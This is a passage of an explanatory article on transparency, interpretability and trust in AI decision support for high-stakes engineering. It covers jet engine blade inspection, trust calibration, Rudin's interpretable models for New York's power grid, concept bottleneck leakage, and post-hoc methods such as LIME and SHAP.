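# Transparency and trust in AI decision support for high-stakes engineering

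## Decision support, black boxes and trust: the terms explained

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Engineers use it when they inspect parts, plan maintenance, run power grids, direct air traffic and approve designs. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a model to past examples instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. The resulting model can be accurate without giving the engineer a usable explanation of how it reached a particular answer. Researchers, regulators and engineers disagree about whether, and under what conditions, anyone should act on such an answer when a mistake could kill people or destroy a plant.

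Jet engine inspection shows the problem on a small scale, and engine makers already supply AI for it. GE Aerospace describes a tool that photographs turbine blades and guides technicians to the images they should review. According to AIN's *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase* (2026), Pratt & Whitney has bought an Amsterdam company whose software analyses video from borescopes, the thin cameras that inspectors feed into an engine. An inspector in an overhaul shop might use such a tool on a hollow titanium fan blade and get a score of 0.97 that the blade is sound. But the screen also shows a faint bright spot, which may be a crack beneath the surface or only a flaw in the paint. The inspector can pass the blade or hold it back for another test, and either way the inspector's name goes on the record.

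### What makes the decision high-stakes

Inspectors have had to judge such a bright spot without AI. In February 2018, a fan blade broke in the right engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 over the Pacific. In its *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started inside the blade. Pratt & Whitney had examined the blade twice with thermal acoustic imaging. In this method, sound energy shakes the blade, the faces of any crack rub together, and a sensor detects the heat from the friction. The images from 2010 showed a small indication where the crack began, and those from 2015 showed a larger one. Inspectors passed the blade both times, and the 2015 record has the note "paint".

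Everyone aboard that aircraft landed unhurt. In February 2021 another 777 lost a blade of the same type minutes after leaving Denver. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the engine burned for the rest of the flight and wreckage fell over about 40 acres, including a public park. Again nobody was injured, but the outcome could easily have been worse, and nobody can undo a crash. A good average therefore offers little reassurance when the stakes are this high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions with handwriting recognition and online advertising, the low-stakes tasks for which machine learning essentially developed, and warns that in a high-stakes decision even one false negative or false positive could be too many.

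Failures are also rare, so an inspector's experience with a tool can mislead. Suppose one blade in a thousand has a crack. A tool that classed every blade as sound would be right 99.9 percent of the time and would never find a crack. An inspector who handled 500 blades a year would see a cracked one about once every two years, and so could use the tool for a long time and see almost only correct answers.

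Feedback might correct this, but inspectors get little of it. The inspector who passed the blade in 2015 told investigators that the engineers never reported back on whether the blades sent to them for rejection had been faulty, and the NTSB named this lack of feedback as a contributing cause. Inspectors find out even later, if at all, about faults in blades they passed. The blade passed in 2015 broke in 2018, and the Denver blade broke about five years after its last inspection.

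Someone is also accountable for the decision. In 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, issued guidance on machine learning that includes damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and heat images among its use cases. The guidance defines accountability as requiring people to be able to explain their aims, motivations and reasons. An inspector whose only reason is a score of 0.97 would struggle to do that.

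### Two ways to be a black box

The inspector cannot see how the tool got from the image to the number, or tell what the number means. If 0.97 is the probability that the blade is good, the blade has a 3 percent chance of being cracked, thirty times the average in the imaginary shop above, and the inspector should be alarmed. If it is only a ranking score, and most good blades also score near 0.97, the inspector need not be alarmed.

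A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible causes. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. A contract or a regulator can require a company to disclose a proprietary model, but disclosure does not make a complicated model understandable. An inspector given every parameter of a large neural network still could not follow how it works. Even a simple rule can be a black box if the vendor keeps it secret. AIN describes the borescope software that Pratt & Whitney bought as proprietary, so an airline that sends its engines in for inspection could face a black box however simple the code is.

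### Readable, explained and traceable

People who want to see inside a black box often ask for "transparency" or "interpretability", but these words have several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers praised models as interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and concluded that it refers to more than one concept. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by the levels of transparency that Lipton proposed.

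Lipton's strictest level is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A decision tree with five questions meets this standard, but one with five thousand does not, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a long rule list. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp, such as "the hot spot is longer than two millimetres", even if the whole model is too large to work through. The parts can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on a single solution,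 but they have no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. This matters to a shop that plans to retrain its tool every year, but very little to an inspector examining a single blade.

From here on, an interpretable model means one built so that a person can read directly how it computes its output. Rudin stresses that the constraint that makes a model interpretable varies with the field. It may be a limit on the number of inputs, or a rule that risk can only rise as a measured defect grows. A concept bottleneck model applies the idea to images. The network first detects named concepts, such as "crack", "paint flaw" and "loose grit", and then predicts only from those.

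A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a separate method that leaves the black box unchanged. The method may shade the pixels that most affected the score, fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour for cases similar to this blade, retrieve similar blades from the past, or generate a sentence of text. The most important property of the explanation is faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computed. Suppose the tool's score depends on the shape of the hot spot, but an explaining model reproduces the scores almost perfectly from the age of the blade, because older blades have more hot spots. The explanation is then false even though the predictions agree, because the tool did not use the blade's age. Lipton adds that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately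 or not.

Lipton also observes that people are interpretable only in this after-the-fact way. The note "paint", for example, preserved the reason the inspector gave in 2015, but no one can tell from it how the inspector judged the spot.

EASA defines traceability, for data, as the ability to track an input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making. In the wider sense needed here, it is the ability to follow a result back through records to the data, the requirements, the model version and the people behind it. For the imaginary blade, this would mean knowing which images trained the tool, who labelled them, which version produced the 0.97, and who signed. These records would not explain why the score was 0.97. A model can be traceable without being readable, or the reverse. Good records also make it possible to review a decision, but the reviewers can still be wrong. After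 the 2018 failure, stored images allowed Pratt & Whitney to review its inspection records for all 9,606 blades of the type. The Denver blade was among those whose data were re-examined, and according to the NTSB, the reviewers again saw nothing anomalous in it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is therefore an attitude the inspector holds. Reliance is the inspector's behaviour, either following the tool's advice or overriding it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the tool that would justify trusting it.

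Trust influences reliance without settling it. An inspector may distrust the tool and follow it anyway because forty blades are waiting, or trust it and still repeat the test out of habit. Official language is not always so careful. EASA's definition of reliance covers both choosing to depend on a system and choosing to trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for keeping the two apart, because a rise in trust does not reveal whether people follow the right advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. When the score reads "sound", there are four possible outcomes:

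| | The inspector passes the blade | The inspector holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| The blade is sound | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the shop delays or scraps a good blade |
| The blade is cracked | Overreliance: a cracked blade flies | Appropriate reliance: another test can find the crack |

Accepting wrong advice (overreliance) is much more harmful than rejecting correct advice (underreliance), so a sensible inspector will accept a good deal of underreliance to avoid a little overreliance.

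Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, meaning that how much a person trusts a system matches what the system can do. Their diagram plots trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

The inspector can trust the tool too much or too little. After two years of "sound" scores that nobody has contradicted, the inspector becomes more confident in the tool. Then the shop changes the paint it applies before imaging, and the tool, which was not trained on this paint, starts to miss cracks. The blades are now outside the tool's operating domain, the range of conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. Nothing on the screen looks different, so the inspector's trust stays high even though it is unjustified.

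Suppose instead that the tool flags three blades in its first week and further tests find nothing wrong with them. The inspector decides that it gives too many false alarms. A month later it correctly flags a faint spot, and the inspector dismisses the spot as camera noise. Here the inspector's trust is low and mistaken. Something similar may have happened with the Denver blade. Fortune (2023) reported that software found two low-level indications in 2016 and that an inspector dismissed them as camera noise or loose grit. The NTSB attributes the indications only to "inspection imagery", so it is unclear how much the software did by itself.

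Calibration on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. It is poor if the shop replaces a tool that misses one crack in three with one that misses one in fifty and the inspector's trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust fits the particular part of the system and the particular time. An inspector might have high trust in the tool for surface cracks and low trust for internal ones, or trust it less on a morning when the sensor is malfunctioning. Lipton makes a related point about which cases a model gets wrong. If it errs only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control is not expected to make results worse, but a model that misses what any inspector would catch needs an inspector beside it, even if its average accuracy is high.

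Lee and See sort the information an inspector needs to calibrate trust under three headings. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. Manufacturers' figures do not always help an inspector judge performance. Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*, announced detection rates about 34 percent higher than those of the previous version of the model, but an inspector cannot tell from a relative gain how many defects the new version still misses.

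Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". They also anticipated, but did not resolve, a conflict between reliability and ease of understanding. Very reliable automation may need algorithms that operators can hardly understand, but in some circumstances a simpler, less capable system could serve better because people would know when to doubt it.

### Where the views part

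Most of the dispute since then concerns which kind of information should matter most. Rudin and others who put process first argue that high-stakes advice should come from interpretable models, because an explanation added later may misstate what the black box computed. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep the most accurate model available and explain each answer to the engineer. A more radical camp puts performance first and would rely on a system that nobody understands if tests across its operating domain show that it works. Others would leave the model opaque and check each answer independently, as the inspector does by sending the blade for an ultrasonic test.

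Alongside any of these, regulators in aviation and nuclear power demand a documented record that connects the system's behaviour to its requirements, data and tests. For machine learning, part of that record is learning assurance, which is documented evidence that a trained model's data, training and testing give the intended behaviour at the required performance. Lee and See remark that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Learning assurance can be seen as an attempt to give people similar grounds for trusting software.

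Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy to give up so that an engineer can give reasons, but much of it is about facts. If interpretable models predict as well as black boxes on the data that engineers actually have, the case for tolerating opacity is much weaker. If they predict worse, someone has to decide how many more missed cracks to accept in exchange for a readable model. Post-hoc explanations are useful to the inspector only if they help to tell right advice from wrong, and they could instead make all advice more persuasive. Testing can replace understanding only if a shop can gather enough cracked blades to test on, and checking each answer makes sense only if the check takes less work than redoing the whole job. All of these positions also assume something about why working engineers start or stop trusting a tool.

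## The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for interpretable models. Most examples in her 2018 paper are from courts and hospitals, but she came to the subject through years of work predicting failures in New York's power grid.

### Why an added explanation falls short

Suppose a power company uses a black box to predict which of its transformers will fail, and a second, simpler model to explain the predictions. If the simple model matched the black box on every possible transformer, the company could use the simple model alone. So if the company needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some transformers.

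Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. It is wrong the other 10 percent, and the engineer cannot tell when. Suppose the black box treats high hydrogen in a transformer's oil as a warning sign only when the load is heavy, while the explanation always treats it as one. If most transformers with high hydrogen also carry heavy loads, the mismatch will rarely show. But when a lightly loaded transformer has high hydrogen, the explanation gives the engineer a reason that the black box did not use.

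This argument proves that a simpler explanation fails somewhere, but not that the failures are common or that they fall on the cases engineers care about. Rudin also draws a stronger conclusion, that if people cannot trust the explanations, they cannot trust the black box either. That follows only if the explanation was the main reason for trusting the black box. Engineers rely on many instruments with known error rates, and a company might trust a black box because of its test record and ignore the explanations.

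Her practical arguments do not depend on that step. One concerns knowledge missing from the database. Many US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its more than 130 factors do not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A maintenance engineer who hears that a contractor hit a cable last week has the same problem. Unless the engineer can see what the model already counts, they cannot sensibly decide how far to raise the risk.

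Long input lists also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With five entries the chance is about 5 percent, and someone can check all five before acting on the result.

Another argument for readable models is that they are easier to debug. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. She concedes that explaining the black box would have exposed this fault too. But a team that adds a second model to explain the first has to troubleshoot both, and when an explanation looks odd, the team has to work out which model is at fault.

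Rudin suggests two rules that stop short of a ban on black boxes. The first would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often interpretable models perform as well as black boxes, which Rudin believes is very often.

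### Trees, scorecards and curves

Interpretable models take more work to build than the name suggests. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the transformer over 40 years old?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Older training programs choose the best first question, then the best second one, and never go back to reconsider. Rudin says such programs might use 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. Newer programs look for the best tree as a whole, which means the one with the lowest value of

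error rate on the training data + λ × size of the tree

The size is the number of end points, or the number of rules if the model is a list of rules. The number λ is the penalty for each end point or rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Searching through every possible model could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset, so the programs rely on theorems that rule out huge groups of models at once. For a set of Florida criminal records, one of the programs, CORELS, took less than a minute to find the best possible rule list, which has three rules.

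A scorecard is simpler still: it adds up a few points for each risk factor. Doctors have drawn up hundreds of scorecards by hand. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped develop, chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10. It balances prediction error against the number of factors, as the formula above does.

Both methods mostly treat a factor as present or absent. A generalized additive model allows it to vary smoothly:

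log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of failure, and the left-hand side is called the log-odds. Each x is one measurement, such as the transformer's age, and each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. The engineer can look at the curves one at a time. The curve for hydrogen might stay flat up to some concentration and then climb steeply. If it dipped again at very high concentrations, the engineer would know to ask why. Because the model only adds the curves together, the shape of each curve never depends on the values of the other measurements. If load matters more on hot days, the builder has to add a joint term for load and temperature, which is harder to read than a single curve.

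### A transformer with a broken sensor

Faults inside a transformer can break down its oil and release hydrogen, so a hydrogen sensor gives an early warning. A very small additive model might start at −4 and add to that value for each of three risk factors. One transformer shows all three, but the engineer knows that its hydrogen sensor is broken and always reads high.

| | Model as built | Without the hydrogen term |
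|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| High hydrogen | +1.5 | |
| Old age | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Heavy load | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total log-odds | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Probability of failure | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last row comes from the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The engineer can do the whole correction on paper, and the risk drops from one in three to one in ten.

The engineer should be careful with that second figure, because removing the hydrogen term assumes that the hydrogen is normal when its level is unknown. If one in five old, heavily loaded transformers has high hydrogen, the fair estimate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.15. A readable model makes this adjustment easy, but the engineer still has to think of it.

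An engineer using a black-box model could also enter a normal hydrogen reading and run the prediction again. This works if the model uses the reading in one place. But a model with hundreds of inputs may also use the same sensor's data in a monthly average, a rate of change and a ratio to another gas. If the engineer corrects one of these and misses the others, the prediction will be based on a combination of inputs that no real transformer would have.

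The same example shows why programs like RiskSLIM exist. The engineer might turn this model into a scorecard by hand by making each point worth 0.5 and rounding, which gives 3 points for hydrogen, 2 for age and 2 for load. The total log-odds become −0.5 and the probability becomes 0.38, so rounding one term changes the probability by five percentage points. Rudin reports that scorecards made by rounding tend to be inaccurate. RiskSLIM avoids this by searching among whole numbers from the start.

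### New York's manholes and cables

Con Edison, New York's power company, has about 94,000 miles of underground cable, some of it from Thomas Edison's time. The insulation on old cables breaks down over months or years and can catch fire, causing manholes to smoke, burn or explode. In 2004 the company began working with researchers at Columbia University to find out whether its records could predict such failures. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting models, which rank equipment by how likely it is to fail. The rankings cover more than 1,000 high-voltage feeder cables, about 150,000 cable sections, as many joints, 50,000 transformers, and 50,000 manholes and service boxes.

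Most of the labour went into the data. The team had to match cable records from the accounting department to manholes, and to extract past events from notes that dispatchers had typed in a hurry, spelling "service box" in at least 38 ways. The manhole model itself is a weighted sum:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₙhₙ

Each h is a fact about the manhole, such as how many serious events it has had or how many of its cables date from the 1930s, and each λ is a weight set during training. The training procedure compares manholes that had a serious event with manholes that did not, and adds a penalty whenever the safe one scores too high. It then raises the total penalty for each safe manhole to a power p. A large p gives the largest penalties more influence, so training focuses on reducing errors at the top of the list, where repair crews will start.

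Con Edison tested the ranking on events that the researchers had not seen. In the Bronx, 18 manholes had a fire or explosion in 2009, and 8 of them were in the top tenth of the list. A random list would have put about two there. The sample is small, but before the project many of the company's engineers had doubted that anyone could predict these events at all.

Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014), in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, say that with data this messy, black boxes were "not useful nor convincing", because both the researchers and the company's engineers had to verify every step. They built a tool, which the engineers called the "report card", that lists the past events, inspections and cables behind any manhole's rank. The report card for one manhole in Chinatown shows 14 past events, ten of which started in that manhole, and cables installed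 between 1931 and 2004. Before the tool existed, studying a single manhole took days, and the results were still incomplete.

Engineers could also correct the model's inputs because they understood what each one meant. For example, the team left out the number of neutral cables (those that normally carry no current). Crews often install more of these after a serious event, so a manhole with many neutral cables has probably had trouble in the past. The company's records showed only the present-day cables, so a model trained on them would have appeared to predict events when it was detecting the repairs that followed. Someone who knows how crews work can spot this problem much more easily in a list of named inputs than in the output of an opaque network.

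The readable weights were also useful for planning. Steve Ierome, a veteran Con Edison engineer, had suggested that past trouble at a manhole, even minor trouble, predicts serious trouble, and the model supported this. Cable age mattered less than past events, so the company learned that replacing only its oldest cables would be a poor use of money.

This is good evidence that a readable model can work on a large and dangerous system and that engineers will use it, but weaker evidence that readability was necessary. The system's builders reported its advantages themselves, and they did not compare engineers who had the readable ranking with engineers who had an opaque one. Rudin and colleagues also found that the most vulnerable manholes had 25 percent fewer events after urgent repairs, but that measures the value of the repairs, because an opaque ranking of the same quality would have sent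 the crews to the same manholes.

### Readable and wrong

A readable model can be wrong. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up the first criminal scorecard, which predicted who would break parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the scoring was still prejudiced.

In a subtler case in New York, some of the grid's records gave times in Greenwich Mean Time and others in local time, so some consequences of a failure appeared to come before it. According to Rudin and colleagues, their systems then made perfect predictions for the wrong reasons. Reading the weights would not necessarily have revealed the error, since an engineer would expect a power disturbance just before an outage. The perfect score, which is a reason to be suspicious of any model, was more likely to reveal it.

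Readable models have the advantage that their errors are open to view, but this helps only if someone looks and can recognise the error. A critic can point to the line about immigrants and demand its removal, whereas a network could absorb the same prejudice without any line to point to. But a reader could not recognise a wrong time zone introduced three steps back in the data. Engineers therefore need to test a readable model on new cases, as Con Edison did, just as they would a black box.

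### When there are too many terms

Rudin justifies small models by citing psychological research which found that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Her own grid models are far larger. The manhole ranking draws on hundreds of facts, and the feeder ranking on about 300. Because the patterns of failure keep changing, the company's computers rebuild the feeder model every four hours, which is too often for anyone to read 300 new weights each time. In Lipton's terms, these models are decomposable but not simulatable.

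The manhole ranking also depended on a less readable model. To train the ranking, the team first needed to know which past events were serious, so it used a separate program to sort the dispatchers' notes. Rudin and colleagues say that this program weighed 5,000 to 7,000 variables for Manhattan and up to 15,000 for Brooklyn. Engineers had labelled the examples from which it first learned, but no engineer could read through the resulting model, which defined a "serious event" for the ranking.

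One response is to summarise. For the feeders, the team added up the weights in each category and drew a bar for each total, which showed that disturbances in the power supply were the strongest predictor in both hot and snowy weather. The report card similarly summarises a single manhole. These summaries help, but they leave things out, and a critic could fairly say that they have begun to resemble the explanations Rudin objects to. The difference is that an engineer who doubts a summary can check it against the actual weights.

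Another response is to insist on small models and accept their drawbacks. Each case may also need only a short part of a long rule list, so an engineer checking one transformer has little to read. The choice often depends on what else the system has to do. *Interpretability of the ML Based State of Risk Predictions* (2025) uses outage logs and weather data from a power system in Texas to show how the design requirements for a model of outage risk can affect its interpretability. A company that wants hourly forecasts for every line, for instance, may find it hard to keep the model small enough to read.

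### Readable models for images

None of this helps much with the fan blade from the previous section. A thermal image has many thousands of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to an inspector. Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to get round this. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe them as two functions in a row:

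y = f(g(x))

The first function, g, is usually a deep neural network that scores the image x between 0 and 1 on each concept in a fixed list. The second, f, is usually a simple weighted sum, much like the transformer model, and turns the concept scores into the prediction y. In one of the models that Bogani and colleagues built, g scores a photograph of a sparrow on six features, such as a striped chest or a white throat, and f uses these scores to classify the bird as one of two species.

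The user can correct the output of g before f uses it. If g misses the stripes on a bird's chest, the user switches "striped chest" on, and f recalculates the species from the corrected list. A blade inspector could do the same. Suppose the screen shows "paint flaw: yes, crack: no" and a verdict of "sound", but the inspector has just stripped the paint and the bright spot is still there. The inspector can switch "paint flaw" off and see whether the verdict changes. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people, and found that the models improved users' decisions only under certain conditions.

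In addition to the usual training data, such a model needs someone to mark each concept in each training image. The sparrow model used 28,470 of these marks. For blades, the marks would have to come from inspectors or from cutting blades open. Developers can then train g and f separately, train g first and then f on its output, or train both together, and the choice matters a great deal.

### When concepts carry hidden information

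The concept scores are supposed to be the only route from the image to the prediction, and each is supposed to measure the concept it is named after. But a score can also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose one overhaul shop sends in more cracked blades than the others, and its images have a slightly different background. If developers train g and f together, training can reduce errors by giving that shop's blades a paint-flaw score of 0.9 and all other blades 0.7. The screen shows "paint flaw: yes" for both, but f uses the difference, so the verdict depends partly on which shop sent the blade.

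Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. When the inspector changes the paint-flaw score from 0.9 to 0, the correction also removes the hidden information about the shop, so the verdict may change for a reason unrelated to paint. As *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues, a model can detect its concepts accurately and still leak, because an accurate score can also contain other information.

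*Measuring What Matters* (2026) and *CBM-Bench* (2026) both measure the problem by comparing each concept score with the truth. The second gives this formula for concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(cᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone looks at the blade. I(cᵢ, y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's score removes, and I(cᵢ*, y) is how much the true presence or absence of the concept removes. If knowing whether there is a paint flaw removes 10 percent of the uncertainty, and the model's paint-flaw score removes 15 percent, the leakage is 0.05. *Measuring What Matters* found an average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model in a single training run. A variant that describes each concept with a list of numbers, which leaves more room for hidden information, had a leakage of 0.098.

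*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves the most damaging result for these models. It applies when a network has already turned each image into d numbers from which a simple rule can separate the classes. If developers then replace the concepts with random, meaningless ones, the classes very probably stay separable, provided the number of concepts is large enough in proportion to d. So a model with hundreds of concepts may predict well even if the concepts mean nothing, and its accuracy is no evidence that it reasons as its labels suggest.

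Researchers have found several ways to reduce leakage. The simplest is to make g answer yes or no. Six yes-or-no concepts allow only 64 combinations, so g can pass little extra information to f. Developers can also train f on the concepts that people marked instead of g's scores, so that f cannot learn a code hidden in those scores. *Concept Flow Models* splits the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with a few concepts of its own. With m branching points, it would take about m times as many random concepts to produce the same leakage.

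*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that a buyer could ask a vendor to run. The developers shuffle the concept marks, so that each training image gets the marks of some other image, and train the model again. The concepts are now useless, so a model that depends on them should do no better than guessing. If it still predicts well, information is leaking past the concepts. In a second test, the developers replace the model's concept scores with the true values. A drop in accuracy means the model was using information other than the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, while an existing design that learns without human concept marks leaked strongly.

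A low leakage score does not necessarily mean that a model's concepts explain its answers. One model in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no leakage, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. An inspector who relied on that model's concept list would learn almost nothing about how it reached its answer.

Preventing leakage can also make predictions worse. A short list of concepts may leave out something that matters, such as an odd texture that no one has named, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting f to the concepts can then greatly reduce performance. Several designs therefore give f a second input directly from the image. An inspector can correct every concept in such a model and still not control its prediction, which removes much of the reason for using concepts.

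Even without leakage, g remains a black box. The inspector can read that the verdict was "unsafe" because g detected a crack, but not why g detected one. This matters less when people can check the concept themselves, as they can with the stripes on a sparrow or a nick on the edge of a blade. But for a faint spot in a thermal image, the hardest part of the decision is telling a crack from a paint flaw, and the inspector cannot follow how a neural network does that.

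## The case for explaining a black box after it has answered

Defenders of post-hoc explanation start from the idea that if a neural network has to do the hardest part of an inspection, the inspector can at least try to find out what the network responded to.

### Data with no readable inputs

The transformer model in the previous section was easy to read because its inputs already meant something to an engineer. Much engineering data is harder to interpret. A vibration sensor on a bearing may take 20,000 readings a second, and a single reading means nothing on its own, nor does a single pixel in a thermal image. The meaning of a word such as "replaced" in a maintenance note depends on the words around it. To use a readable model, someone must first convert such data into meaningful quantities, which requires knowing in advance which patterns matter. A deep network learns patterns directly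 from the data, including some that nobody thought to measure.

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time and gives no reasons, and a doctor who is wrong 15 percent of the time and can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool, and they advise using interpretable models wherever performance allows. A defender of post-hoc explanation would reply that choosing the doctor means 13 more errors in every hundred cases, and that it would be better to keep the tool and explain its answers afterward.

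An expert can then compare those reasons with what is known about the machine. When the outer ring of a ball bearing has a pit in it, each passing ball strikes the pit, and the number of strikes per second is roughly

f = (N / 2) × s × (1 − d / D)

Here N is the number of balls, s is the shaft speed in turns per second, d is the ball diameter, and D is the diameter of the circle the balls travel around. With nine balls, 30 turns per second and d / D = 0.2, the result is 108 strikes per second. If a network reports a damaged outer ring and the explanation highlights vibration at 108 hertz and its multiples, the engineer has a physical reason to take the warning seriously. If the explanation highlights 50 hertz, the frequency of mains electricity in much of the world, the network may only have learned to recognise electrical noise from the bench where someone recorded the damaged bearings.

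Defenders also answer Rudin's proof that a simple explanation must be wrong for some cases. The proof concerns a single simple model used to approximate the black box in every case. An engineer examining one bearing needs an explanation that holds for that bearing, and a method can produce a new explanation for each case.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016 to explain a black box's outputs after it has produced them. "Model-agnostic" means the method only needs to send inputs to the black box and collect the outputs, so a customer can use it on a proprietary model without the vendor's help.

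Take a black box that reads maintenance notes and predicts which pumps will fail within a month. One note reads "seal weeping again, topped up oil". LIME makes thousands of copies of the note with random words missing, runs each copy through the black box, and records the predictions. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies that are closest to the original most heavily. If predictions fall sharply whenever "weeping" is missing, that word gets a large weight. For images, LIME blanks out patches instead of words. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that gives the lowest value of

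L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how far g departs from the black box f on the altered copies, with π weighting each copy by its closeness. The second term penalizes complexity, like the penalty that keeps decision trees small.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw that a model's accuracy did not reveal. They had trained the model to separate online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 percent of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99 percent of the messages containing "Posting" were about atheism. A model trained on maintenance notes could similarly learn to rely on the name of the technician who usually gets the worst pumps.

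### Dividing the credit for an alarm

Another black box uses a pump's vibration and temperature to estimate the probability that the pump needs attention. The probability is 0.10 when both readings are normal, 0.30 when only vibration is high, 0.20 when only temperature is high, and 0.60 when both are high. The engineer wants to know how much each reading contributed to the rise of 0.50 for a pump with both high. High vibration alone adds 0.20 and high temperature alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both readings are high.

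The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953: how to divide winnings among players who earned them jointly. Lundberg and Lee applied the solution to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and n is the number of inputs in total. The term v(S) is the black box's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are at a baseline. The formula amounts to introducing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Two inputs have only two orders:

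| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each reading gets its separate effect plus half of the joint effect. That gives vibration 0.30 and temperature 0.20, which add up to the full rise of 0.50.

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Shapley's proof that the rule it uses to divide credit among inputs is the only one that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total. An input that never changes the output must get no credit, and two inputs with identical effects must get equal credit. If a model is the sum of two smaller ones, each input's credit must be the sum of its credits in those two.

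The drawback is the amount of calculation. Thirty sensors have more than a billion possible combinations (2³⁰), so SHAP programs usually sample them or use shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as decision trees.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each part affected the score. The most direct method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter, a quantity called the gradient. Training a network already requires similar calculations, so a computer can do this for all pixels in one pass.

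Gradients can mislead when the network's confidence is very high. If a hot spot is so bright that a little more brightness makes no difference, the gradient there is close to zero, even though the spot determined the network's answer. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by starting with a blank image, fading in the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way.

Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the network's later layers. These contain grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image:

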